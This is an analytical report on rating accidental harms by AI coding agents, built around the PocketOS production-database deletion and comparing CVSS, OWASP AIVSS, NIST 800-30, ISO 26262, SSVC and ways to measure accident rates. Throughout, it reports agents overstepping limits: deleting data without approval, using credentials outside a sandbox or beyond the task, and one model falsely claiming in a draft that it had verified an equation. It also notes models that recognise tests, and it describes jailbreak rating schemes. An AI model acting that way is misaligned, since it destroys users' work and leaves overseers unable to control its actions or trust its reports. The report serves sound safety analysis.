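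Weighting the factors equally is also a problem. The assistant in the goal manipulation example has no external tools, and the only harm it does is give inaccurate answers. It still gets full points for six other factors, including memory and natural language use, and its score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. Tools make up only one-tenth of the sum, although an agent with no tools can't delete a file. The adapted OWASP rating had the same weakness, and using access as an initial check would help here too.

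OWASP wants a committee to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release, using both AIVSS scores and its own judgement, and to order deeper reviews for the riskier agents. If nearly every finding about a capable agent is High or Critical, the committee will have to rely mostly on its own judgement.

### OWASP's answers

OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. A rise from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP tells analysts not to average scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

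This is sensible advice for reading a single score, and it means that whether PocketOS deserves 9.2 or 9.1 doesn't matter. But it makes the bunching worse, because if scores in the same band are equivalent, the ten examples have only two levels of severity, whereas the CVSS scores they started from had four. The advice also fits awkwardly with the formula, which averages ordinal ratings by dividing the factor sum by ten, then multiplies the result by a distance on the CVSS scale. The multiplication would mean little unless that distance were a true measurement.

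OWASP also argues that its uplift can significantly reorder findings, so that a flaw with a low CVSS score may rank above a higher-scoring one in a less powerful agent. This is possible in principle and would be useful, but it happens once in the ten examples. Cascading failures score below identity impersonation before the uplift (7.1 against 7.4) and above it afterwards (9.4 against 9.3). Both final scores are Critical, so the change of order doesn't matter under OWASP's own rule.

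OWASP's reply about large uplifts is better. When the uplift is much bigger than the base score, as in the goal manipulation example, OWASP takes this as a sign that the danger comes mainly from how the company has deployed the agent. The right response is to give the agent less autonomy, fewer tools and a shorter memory, or to supervise it more closely, because patching the technical flaw will barely change the score. This is usually good advice for accidents. At PocketOS, for example, narrowing the token's permissions would have helped more than any patch to the model.

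However, the formula would lead to that advice whatever the facts were. If a developer completely fixed the flaw behind the goal manipulation example, the base score would drop to 0, but the AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3. The claim that patching hardly helps comes from the arithmetic, and OWASP offers no incident data to support it. The advice is also the same for every harm the agent might do, so a company can't use it to decide which harm to prevent first.

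OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS base scores, even though the two share the same severity bands. A security team therefore can't rank accidents and ordinary vulnerabilities in one queue by scoring the accidents in AIVSS and everything else in CVSS. The project is also drafting a companion based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. OWASP intends the tree to turn an AIVSS severity band into a decision about what to do next that suits the particular organisation.

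### Scores that start from incidents

Other scores made for AI differ mainly in their starting point. PointGuard, a security vendor, has an index that rates incidents, so an analyst can rate the PocketOS deletion as a single event without arguing about which product had a flaw. PointGuard gave the deletion 8.0, which seems reasonable given that the company lost its live data.

One component of that score is a 7 for "exploitability", although nobody exploited anything. The 7 could rate how easily a similar accident might happen elsewhere, or how easily an attacker could have used the same token. These risks have different fixes, and a reader who sees only the 7 can't tell which one it rates. An incident can be scored without a vulnerability, but a component carried over from security scoring can still be defined in terms of an attacker.

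CORTEX, a research framework for scoring risks in AI systems, covers much more than AIVSS. Its categories come from more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, many of which involve no attacker. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting in which an organisation uses the system. Its advantage over AIVSS is that people can apply the starting formula to an accident without pretending there was an attacker.

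The likelihood is hard to estimate. A company can't get it from incident reports, for the same reason that it couldn't get it from Cyera's count, so it would still have to test its own agent or guess. If it guessed, the extra adjustments would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

### Ratings for jailbreaks

The newest AI-specific ratings cover jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity framework when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in drafting it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the scale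 has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and depends on four measures, including how much capability a jailbreak gives the user and how broad that gain is.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating AI jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that this CVSS-style system grades a jailbreak by its scope, the capability gained and how easy it is to deploy.

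These criteria suit deliberate misuse and leave almost nothing to score in an accident. A user who gives a benign instruction isn't trying to get past any safeguard, so there is no jailbreak whose ease of deployment could be rated. The PocketOS deletion also involved no gain in capability, since the token already allowed it. The measure related to scope in Anthropic's draft concerns the range of things a jailbroken model will help with, not the range of systems an agent damages.

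Capability gain compares what someone can do with and without the jailbreak, and that idea would transfer to accidents if a company compared an agent with whatever did the job before. A deployment script holding the PocketOS token would have had the same power to delete the volume, but it would have run only the commands its author had written. The agent could decide on a deletion that nobody had planned, and neither the CVSS base score nor the size of the token's permissions measures that difference.

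## How consistently people assign these scores

Analysts could score the PocketOS deletion up to 3.1 points apart in CVSS 3.1, depending on who they treat as the attacker. That gap was calculated from the scoring rules rather than observed among analysts. Studies of how people score ordinary vulnerabilities give some idea of how reliable a score adapted to accidental agent harms would be.

### Disagreement about ordinary vulnerabilities

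*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work and had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four flaws in version 3.1 from short descriptions. The researchers measured agreement on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced analysts had told them these metrics cause arguments.

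They used Finn's coefficient, which is near 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Flaw | Metric | How participants split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network 70%, Local 30% | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local 60%, Network 40% | 0.21 |
| Intercepted traffic from a banking app | Attack Vector | Network 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% | 0.75 |
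| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76% | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58% | 0.02 |
| Five of these and other flaws | Scope | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The 0.75 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Finn's coefficient treats the options as steps on a scale. A split between neighbouring options, such as Network and Adjacent, therefore counts as only mild disagreement.

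Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser. In the reflected form, the victim has to click a prepared link. In the stored form, the code is saved on a web page and runs when anyone visits it. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but 42% of participants did not.

Scope had the worst results. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged for every flaw, whether FIRST's guidance pointed to Changed or Unchanged, so many were probably following a habit. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." FIRST had already rewritten its explanation of Scope for version 3.1, released more than a year before the survey. For the PocketOS deletion under the user reading, the choice of Scope alone determines whether the score is 6.0 or 7.9.

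Results for three metrics with a bad reputation can't be generalized to all eight, and people may rate the other five more consistently. But Wunder and colleagues left out the impact metrics partly because those metrics depend heavily on context. Survey participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to rate impact, compared with 20 times for the three chosen metrics combined.

Wunder and colleagues also asked what the Availability metric covers, which matters more for scoring deletions. Only 38% of respondents gave FIRST's answer, the performance and operation of the affected component, while 57% thought it covered data too. If analysts scoring a deleted archive split the same way, more than half might record a loss of availability that FIRST's definition excludes. For a flaw like the one in Network-AI, recording that loss would raise the score from 5.5 to 7.1.

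Participants' years of experience with CVSS were unrelated to how often they matched FIRST's guidance. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. These are correlations, and all the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation. Still, they suggest that a company would gain more from keeping a short guide with worked examples of accidents open during scoring than from assigning the scoring to its most senior analyst.

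### The same person, nine months later

Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues had 59 of the participants rescore two flaws they had scored before. 68% of them gave at least one flaw a score in a different severity band than the first time.

That figure is for people, and the rate for individual scores is lower. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The near-even split looks more like noise than the result of people learning something in the meantime, which would probably have moved scores mainly in one direction. Some changes could also be small moves across a boundary, such as from 6.9 to 7.0.

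Inconsistent scoring is a problem for a company that tracks its agents' accidents over time. If the same analyst rates a deletion High in January and a similar one Medium in October, the lower rating might not mean that the agent has become safer.

Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi in which 384 people used CVSS version 2 to score flaws, and 38% of the resulting severity ratings differed from NVD's. Organisations also disagree about how severe a flaw is. *CVSS is dead to us*, a blog post by the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, describes a flaw that his team rated Low and the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored 9.1.

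### Weaknesses that CVSS fits poorly

Two of the weaknesses in the survey by Wunder and colleagues resemble accidents in that an attacker cannot do damage with them directly. One was a missing HTTPOnly flag, a setting that keeps scripts from reading a login cookie. The other was banner disclosure, where a web server reveals which software version it runs.

CVSS gives a score of 0.0 to a weakness that does no damage. Only 7.1% of participants gave that score to the missing flag, and 9.2% gave it to the banner. Some argued these weren't vulnerabilities, while others thought zero would understate the problem. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing a Physical Attack Vector to force a Low score.

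An analyst scoring an accident could easily do the same. The PocketOS deletion can be read in ways that support almost any severity, so an analyst who already thinks it is Critical can pick the network reading, and the vector will look like the reason for the score.

When people scored four flaws a second time, scores for the missing flag changed severity band most often (15 of 27) and scores for banner disclosure least often (11 of 32). A poor fit with CVSS therefore doesn't always make scores erratic. People may settle on a convention, as they seem to have done for banners.

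### Whether the weights are justified

Even if every analyst chose the same metric values, the score would depend on the weights in the formula. In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that FIRST had never published a justification for those weights.

Spring and colleagues mainly object that CVSS treats ordered categories as quantities. Local, Adjacent and Network are in order of distance, but their constants make the step from Adjacent to Network more than three times as large as the step from Local to Adjacent, and FIRST doesn't explain why. The formula then multiplies these numbers by others for unrelated metrics, which Spring and colleagues compared to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The group also objected that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of their own risk. TechTarget interviewed one of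 Spring's co-authors in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

The fullest reply came from Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. Spring wrote it together with members of FIRST's CVSS working group, so the critic helped to test his own criticism. They agreed that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases and that the process behind the formula was opaque. But they argued that security teams mostly need a ranking, and that an unexplained formula is acceptable if it ranks vulnerabilities as experts would. (OWASP likewise asks people to read AIVSS scores as rankings.)

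To test the ranking, 12 members of the working group compared 66 CVSS vectors in pairs, using their own judgement instead of the existing scores. Those vectors cover 90% of the vulnerabilities that NVD had scored with CVSS version 3.1 by January 2021. The formula's scores were close to the group's pooled opinion.

Individual experts were much less consistent than the pool. On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs, and for 14.4% they put the two vectors in opposite orders. One expert repeated the whole exercise and contradicted their earlier answers on 27.9% of the pairs. Another entered every comparison backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. The experts compared finished vectors, so in practice this disagreement would add to any dispute about which values to choose.

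The argument holds for attacks, but nobody asked the experts to rank deletions that involved no attacker. If someone had, the experts might well have ignored half of the metrics.

In version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a ranking based on expert comparisons. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts also decided where each severity band begins in that ranking, to keep the bands compatible with earlier versions. This largely answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, because metrics no longer have individual numbers, but the scores still rest on opinions about attacks.

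Version 4.0 also removed Scope, the metric on which Wunder's participants agreed least. But an analyst now has to decide where the vulnerable system ends, and analysts may disagree about that instead. For PocketOS, there were at least three ways to draw that boundary. The survey took place before version 4.0 came out, so it didn't measure whether agreement improved.

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* offers decision tables for version 4.0's groups of metrics. These could help analysts see which answers affect the result, but analysts would still have to agree on the answers.

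### CVSS and OWASP on AI threats

Research on AI threats has compared scoring systems more often than it has tested whether different people assign the same scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found little variation in several CVSS metrics, but that doesn't show that people score them reliably. If nearly every attack gets the same value for a metric, two people who choose that value without reading the description will agree almost every time.

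*LLM in the Middle*, which draws on 198 papers about attacks and defences, rates threats with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's method. The two systems can give different severities even when the analyst judges the facts the same way. The review's network attack with an exploitability score of 2.8 can't score above 8.8 (High) in CVSS if Scope is unchanged, even at maximum impact. OWASP's method would rate the same attack Critical if its likelihood and impact both averaged 6 or more.

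For accidents, OWASP can instead give a lower rating than CVSS. With the attacker factors set to zero because there was no attacker, OWASP's standard factors rated the PocketOS deletion Medium, while CVSS rated it Critical under the network reading. A study of consistency therefore has to measure agreement within each system separately, so that differences between the scales aren't counted as disagreements between people.

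### Language models as scorers

Language models might make scoring more consistent. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the text descriptions of more than 31,000 CVE entries and compared their answers with the published CVSS 3.1 vectors. They left out the CVE identifiers because a model could use an identifier to reproduce a memorized vector instead of deriving one from the description.

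The table compares the best model on each metric with a baseline that always picks the most common value.

| Metric | Best model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 89% | 73% |
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

The models were 85% accurate on Attack Complexity, but the baseline of labelling every flaw Low was 84% accurate. They improved on the baseline most for Integrity, which is encouraging for scoring deletions, but their accuracy was lowest on Availability, the other metric that matters most for deletions.

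Errors also add up across a vector. If the mistakes of GPT-5, the strongest model overall, were independent across metrics, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of entries. Its mistakes probably cluster, so the true share is likely higher, and newer models may do better.

All six models got the Availability value wrong for the same 28.7% of entries. Combining their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Jafarikhah and colleagues mainly blame descriptions that leave out necessary details. They also asked GPT-4o to explain some of the errors, but a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, as was the PocketOS agent's "confession".

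When six models agree with each other but not with the published value, another possible explanation is that the published value is wrong. The researchers treated the published values as correct, but people assigned them, and most of the people in Wunder's survey misunderstood Availability.

Smaller models that a company can run on its own machines are much less accurate. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, asked such models to predict CVSS scores from short pieces of vulnerable code. The most reliable one had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of around 2.6 points, which is more than the width of the High band.

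A company could score accidents very consistently by giving every incident to the same model with the same prompt. But if the model always treated the agent as the attacker, that would amount to a house rule.

### How to test agreement on accidents

Participants in these studies didn't score accidental agent harms, so a company can't use the results to predict how often its analysts would agree about one. The results still give reason to expect disagreement, because analysts scoring an accident would use the same definitions of Attack Vector, Scope and Availability that already confuse people, and would also have to decide who the attacker was.

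Raters might agree more on impact when they score accidents, though. Wunder's participants had to imagine what an attacker might reach, and many said they lacked the context. After an accident, the loss has already happened, and a good incident report describes it.

An experiment could separate these effects:

- **Cases.** The researchers would write eight accident reports and eight descriptions of ordinary vulnerabilities, all of similar length. Each accident report would state what the agent had access to, what it did, and what the owner lost and recovered.
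- **Systems.** Each participant would use only one of four systems: CVSS 4.0, OWASP's standard factors, a set of OWASP factors adapted to accidents, or AIVSS.
- **Workload.** Each participant would score four cases in random order. Wunder and colleagues settled on four after experts who had scored ten said that they felt depleted.
- **Extra questions.** Participants could mark a metric as not applicable, as well as giving the value that the system demands. They would also say who they had treated as the attacker.
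- **Repeat.** Some participants would score the same cases again several months later.

Having 20 people score each case in each system would require 1,280 assessments, or 320 participants scoring four cases each. That is more participants than Wunder and colleagues recruited, but a second sitting with four new cases would halve the number needed.

The researchers would then calculate agreement for each metric. Because Finn's coefficient overstated agreement on the banking app, they would also publish how many people chose each value beside any coefficient. It would be most useful to compare accidents with ordinary flaws on the same metric. If people agreed about Attack Vector for the flaws but not for the accidents, the likely cause would be that accidents have no attacker. If they disagreed equally about both, the problem would be the metric's definition, and a special rule for accidents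 wouldn't fix it.

The experiment would also need to check whether the scores reflect how bad the accidents are, because people could consistently give a lost temporary folder the same score as a lost production database. A separate group of people who have run production systems could compare the eight accidents two at a time, as Mell's experts did with vectors, and say which was worse.

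## Replacing exploitability with the likelihood of an accident

To score an accident that has no attacker, analysts need to replace the exploitability metrics with ones that describe how accidents happen. A clearer definition of Attack Vector won't help. Other fields have rated accidents for decades, and some of their official methods also cover attacks.

### How NIST rates accidents

OWASP suggests NIST 800-30 as an alternative to its own method. The current edition, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), covers adversarial threats, such as hackers, and non-adversarial ones, such as fires, equipment failures and people who make mistakes in their daily work. The guide predates AI agents, but an agent that deletes the wrong volume during an ordinary task is much like an administrator who does the same.

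For an attack, the analyst considers the attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets. For an accident, the analyst skips all of these and uses a separate table, which expresses likelihood as occurrences per year:

| Likelihood | How often the accident happens |
|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 times a year |
| High | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years |
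| Very low | Less than once in 10 years |

This scale can give different ratings to two agents that would get the same CVSS score. At a company with 52,000 agent runs a year, an accident rate of one in 500 runs means 104 accidents a year, which is rated Very high, while a rate of one in 100,000 means about one accident every two years, which is rated Low.

NIST also asks how likely the event is to do harm once it happens. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a quantitative approach to risk, illustrates this in *Fixing NIST 800-30* with attacks that try to overload a website. The analyst estimates how likely such an attack is, and separately how likely it is to take the site down.

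The likelihood of an accident has the same two parts. An agent sends wrong deletion commands with some frequency, and each command has some chance of causing a lasting loss. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't change how often agents send such commands, but it greatly reduces the chance of lasting loss. NIST's rules improve on CVSS by giving a Low overall likelihood to an accident that happens more than 100 times a year but is very unlikely to do harm.

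Expressing likelihood as a frequency has other advantages. The FAIR Institute points out that people find it easier to picture an event that happens once in 25 years than one with a 4% chance of happening in any year. Frequencies also work better for common accidents. An agent that destroys data twice a week and one that does so twice a day are both almost certain to do it this year, so an annual probability wouldn't distinguish between them.

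NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) rates likelihood partly by how motivated and capable the threat source is, so it has the same problem as OWASP's standard factors. NIST withdrew this edition in 2012, and analysts should check which edition they have.

The main weakness of the 2012 table is that an analyst can fill it in by guessing. NIST provides a scale for how often accidents happen, but a company still has to find out the actual frequency.

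### How car makers separate faults from attacks

A car's brakes can fail because of a fault or because someone hacked the car. The car industry has separate standards for the two, ISO 26262 for faults in electrical and electronic systems and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people and by two other qualities:

- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time gets the highest rating.
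- **Controllability** is whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. The best ratings require that at least 99% of drivers could do so, and the worst applies if fewer than 90% could.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it would take. The standard also lets them use the CVSS exploitability metrics for this, so car makers can use those metrics for attacks without applying them to faults. Safety severity ratings for attacks follow the injury scale in ISO 26262, so the same brake failure gets the same severity rating whether an attack or a fault caused it.

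Both qualities apply well to agents. An agent's exposure is how often it works with access to something valuable. Exposure at PocketOS was higher than Crane realised, because an agent working in staging could read a token for the whole account. Controllability is whether a person could stop the agent's action or undo it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation, so nobody could have stopped it, and Crane couldn't undo it himself. With the 48-hour delay, almost any owner who noticed in time could undo such a deletion.

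But exposure measures how often a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. ISO 26262 leaves the failure rate out at this stage because the risk rating determines how much work engineers must do to make failures rare. It later sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software faults, which it treats as design errors that careful development should prevent. A language model is software, but its mistakes vary from run to run, so a company can measure their rate much as it would for a hardware part. It would need that rate as well as exposure and controllability.

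### SSVC when nobody has exploited anything

In SSVC, the decision-tree method that OWASP plans to pair with AIVSS, an analyst answers a few questions, called decision points, and the tree turns the answers into an instruction about how quickly to act. The version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has four decision points:

| Decision point | Options | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, active | None |
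| Automatable | No, yes | No |
| Technical impact | Partial, total | Total, since the token controlled the whole account |
| Mission and well-being | Low, medium, high | High |

The four decisions, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. With these answers, the PocketOS deletion gets Track*, which means the company should watch the problem closely but can fix it on its normal schedule. If Exploitation were Active and the other answers stayed the same, the decision would be Act, which means fixing the problem as soon as possible. The lack of an attacker therefore lowers the priority by two levels, even though the database was deleted.

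The mission and well-being question still works because it doesn't depend on an attacker. It combines how essential the system is to the organisation with how badly its failure could hurt the public. The threshold for public harm is high, so renters who couldn't collect their cars would probably count as minimal harm. But PocketOS couldn't do its job without the production database, which is enough on its own for a High rating. A staging copy that nobody needs would be rated Low.

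But this answer hardly affects the decision when Exploitation is None. The staging copy gets Track and the production database gets Track*, and the company can fix both on its normal schedule.

SSVC allows organisations to define their own decision points, so a company could replace Exploitation with Occurrence. Its options could be "not seen", "reproduced in a test" and "happened in ordinary use", in place of None, proof of concept and Active. With the rest of the tree unchanged, deleting the production database would get Act and deleting the staging copy would get Track. A sensible engineer would decide much the same without a tree. The measure is crude, though, because an accident that has happened once falls under the same option as one that happens every week.

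### Measuring the accident rate

The accident rate is the share of runs in which the agent, given a benign instruction, causes the harm. To measure it, a company would copy its working environment, fill the copy with data nobody needs, and give the agent the same tools, permissions and standing rules as in production. It would then run the agent many times on tasks from its staff's real work.

After each run, a script should check what has changed in the environment, because the agent's own summary isn't reliable enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

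A test with no accidents doesn't mean the rate is zero. If an agent's true accident rate were 3%, the chance of 100 runs in a row without an accident would be:

0.97^100 = 0.048

An agent that causes an accident in 3% of runs has just under a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without one. By the usual 95% standard, 100 clean runs therefore rule out accident rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. In general, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 500 would take 1,500 clean runs, and below one in 100,000 would take 300,000.

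When accidents do occur in a test, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. With *p* as the share of runs that ended in an accident, *n* as the number of runs, and *z* set to 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three accidents in 100 runs, this gives (0.0492 ± 0.0386) ÷ 1.0384, or roughly 1% to 8.5%.

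The precision needed depends on the decision. For the company with 52,000 runs a year, 1% to 8.5% means between about 500 and 4,400 accidents a year. Every figure in that range is Very high on NIST's scale, so more testing wouldn't change the rating, and a short test can be enough to show that an agent is dangerous. But 100 runs without an accident would still be consistent with anything from no accidents to about 1,500 a year, which covers the entire scale, so a short test can't show that a heavily used agent is safe.

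The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company runs 10 tasks 10 times each and all three accidents come from the same task, it has learned that one task is dangerous, but it knows less about the other work its staff might give the agent than it would from 100 independent runs. Running many different tasks a few times each would give a better estimate of the overall accident rate, though repeating one task many times is better for finding out how often that task goes wrong.

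Few companies can do 300,000 test runs for each kind of accident. For rare but serious harms, it is usually better to assume the accident will eventually happen and test the safeguards. An engineer can check in a few minutes whether a token can delete the production volume, and the answer doesn't vary from run to run.

### Rates in the 2026 system cards

AI developers publish some relevant rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes a test of whether models overwrite a user's work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests of that newer model in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

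| What the test counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a user's changes or data | GPT-5.5 | 12% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna (a smaller model) | 27% |
| Failing the destructive-action test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
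| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures can only be compared within the same test. Mythos Preview's 0.8% doesn't mean it is safer than Mythos 5.2, because the two rates measure different things.

In the overwriting test, OpenAI gives a coding agent a normal task but plants user changes where the agent may destroy them. The instruction is benign, so any damage is accidental. But the 17% rate applies when there are user changes in the agent's way, and most everyday tasks are probably less risky.

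Sol avoided overwriting anything in 83% of cases, but it both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly in only 44%. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect avoidance score, so reports should always give the completion rate alongside the accident rate.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called this test "a scary place to see performance going backwards". OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside the scores, so we can't tell from them whether performance really got worse. A difference between 12% and 17% could easily be chance with 100 tasks per model, but would be hard to explain that way with 1,000.

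Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.6's 8.2% rate on a synthetic backend, meaning simulated systems built for the test. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes takes destructive actions and that Mythos Preview does so much less often. Opus 4.6 is also the model that deleted the PocketOS database, but 8.2% can't be used as the accident rate for that case because the test didn't measure how often an agent in Cursor, with Crane's rules and Railway's API, would delete a volume.

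The Mythos 5.2 test resembles a different part of the PocketOS accident, when the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. Going outside the sandbox doesn't necessarily destroy anything, so the 3.1% rate doesn't measure how often damage occurs. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to justify preferring one model over the other.

OpenAI also tests whether models ask the user to confirm before acting on a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions. These scores would be useful to a company worried about an agent ordering 500 chairs, although a missed confirmation does no harm if the order is correct.

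Rates from real use can look far lower, partly because they may be measured per response rather than per task. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce many during one task. If a task took 100 completions and each had a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 1% of tasks would include one. A company would have to convert this figure before comparing it with its own accident rate.

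Some published counts involve instructions that weren't benign. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 11% to 35%, but the model had been asked to attack something, so the result shouldn't go into a record of accidents.

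### Why a test rate may not match real use

The choice of tasks can change the accident rate more than the choice of model. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, vague wording made agents far more likely to act on the wrong target. A company whose staff write vague requests could have many more accidents than a test with carefully worded requests would predict.

An agent's settings also affect how likely an accident is. OpenAI suspects that Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at the highest levels of reasoning effort, which OpenAI's staff use widely. Standing instructions that emphasised persistence could make the problem worse. A rate of overstepping measured at lower effort might therefore be too low for a team that always uses the maximum.

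A test also measures only the harms its designers thought of. When Anthropic investigated unintended actions by Claude in October, it found cases where the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website and cases where it bypassed a token or a fee to reach data. A test with only deletion tasks would have missed both.

Simulated tools are another source of error, but testers can't reasonably let an agent destroy real systems. For its own coding work, OpenAI took the beginnings of recorded sessions and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them. A separate model imitated the tools, with access to the code as it stood during the original session. When OpenAI asked Sol to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time. With a perfect imitation, the figure would be 50%. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing to a language model,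 but an imitation can look real without reproducing a rare fault, such as an API that skips the undo period.

In the simulation, Sol took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. In one real session, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that uncommitted work may have been lost. OpenAI describes such behaviour as rare in absolute terms and warns that the results don't directly measure safety outside the company.

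Simulations of ordinary chats are easier to check against reality. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's conversations in ChatGPT and compared the results with real traffic, its estimates for different kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough for NIST's scale, where most bands span a factor of 10. But the error could well be larger for coding agents, because their tools have to be simulated too.

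A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

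People usually worry that a model that suspects a test will behave too well, making the measured accident rate too low. The rate could also be too high, because an agent that thinks the data is fake has less reason to be careful with it. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A company can't correct the rate without knowing which effect is stronger. The best check is to compare the test rate with the rate in logs of real use, where the agent sees fewer signs of a test.

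### A complete record for the PocketOS deletion

A company could use the parts of CVSS that work for accidents and put the accident rate in place of the exploitability metrics. For PocketOS, the record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a Railway volume that held the production database |
| Versions | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6; Railway's API before it delayed deletions |
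| System boundary | The agent and the Railway account, as one system |
| CVSS impact on that system | Confidentiality None, integrity High, availability High |
| CVSS impact on other systems | None |
| Harm outside CVSS | Rental firms had no record of their bookings on the Saturday |
| Recovery | Irrecoverable by the user; Railway restored the data about two days later |
| Trigger | Ordinary: a credential mismatch during routine work in staging |
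| Safeguard that failed | The rule against destructive commands covered only git |
| Safeguards missing | A limit on the token, a confirmation step, an undo period for API deletions, and separate backups |
| Accident rate | Unknown |
| Separate attack score | CVSS 3.1: 8.1 (High), for someone who steals the token |

The record has no overall CVSS score because a valid vector needs the exploitability metrics. A company should label the impact values as such so that nobody mistakes them for an overall score.

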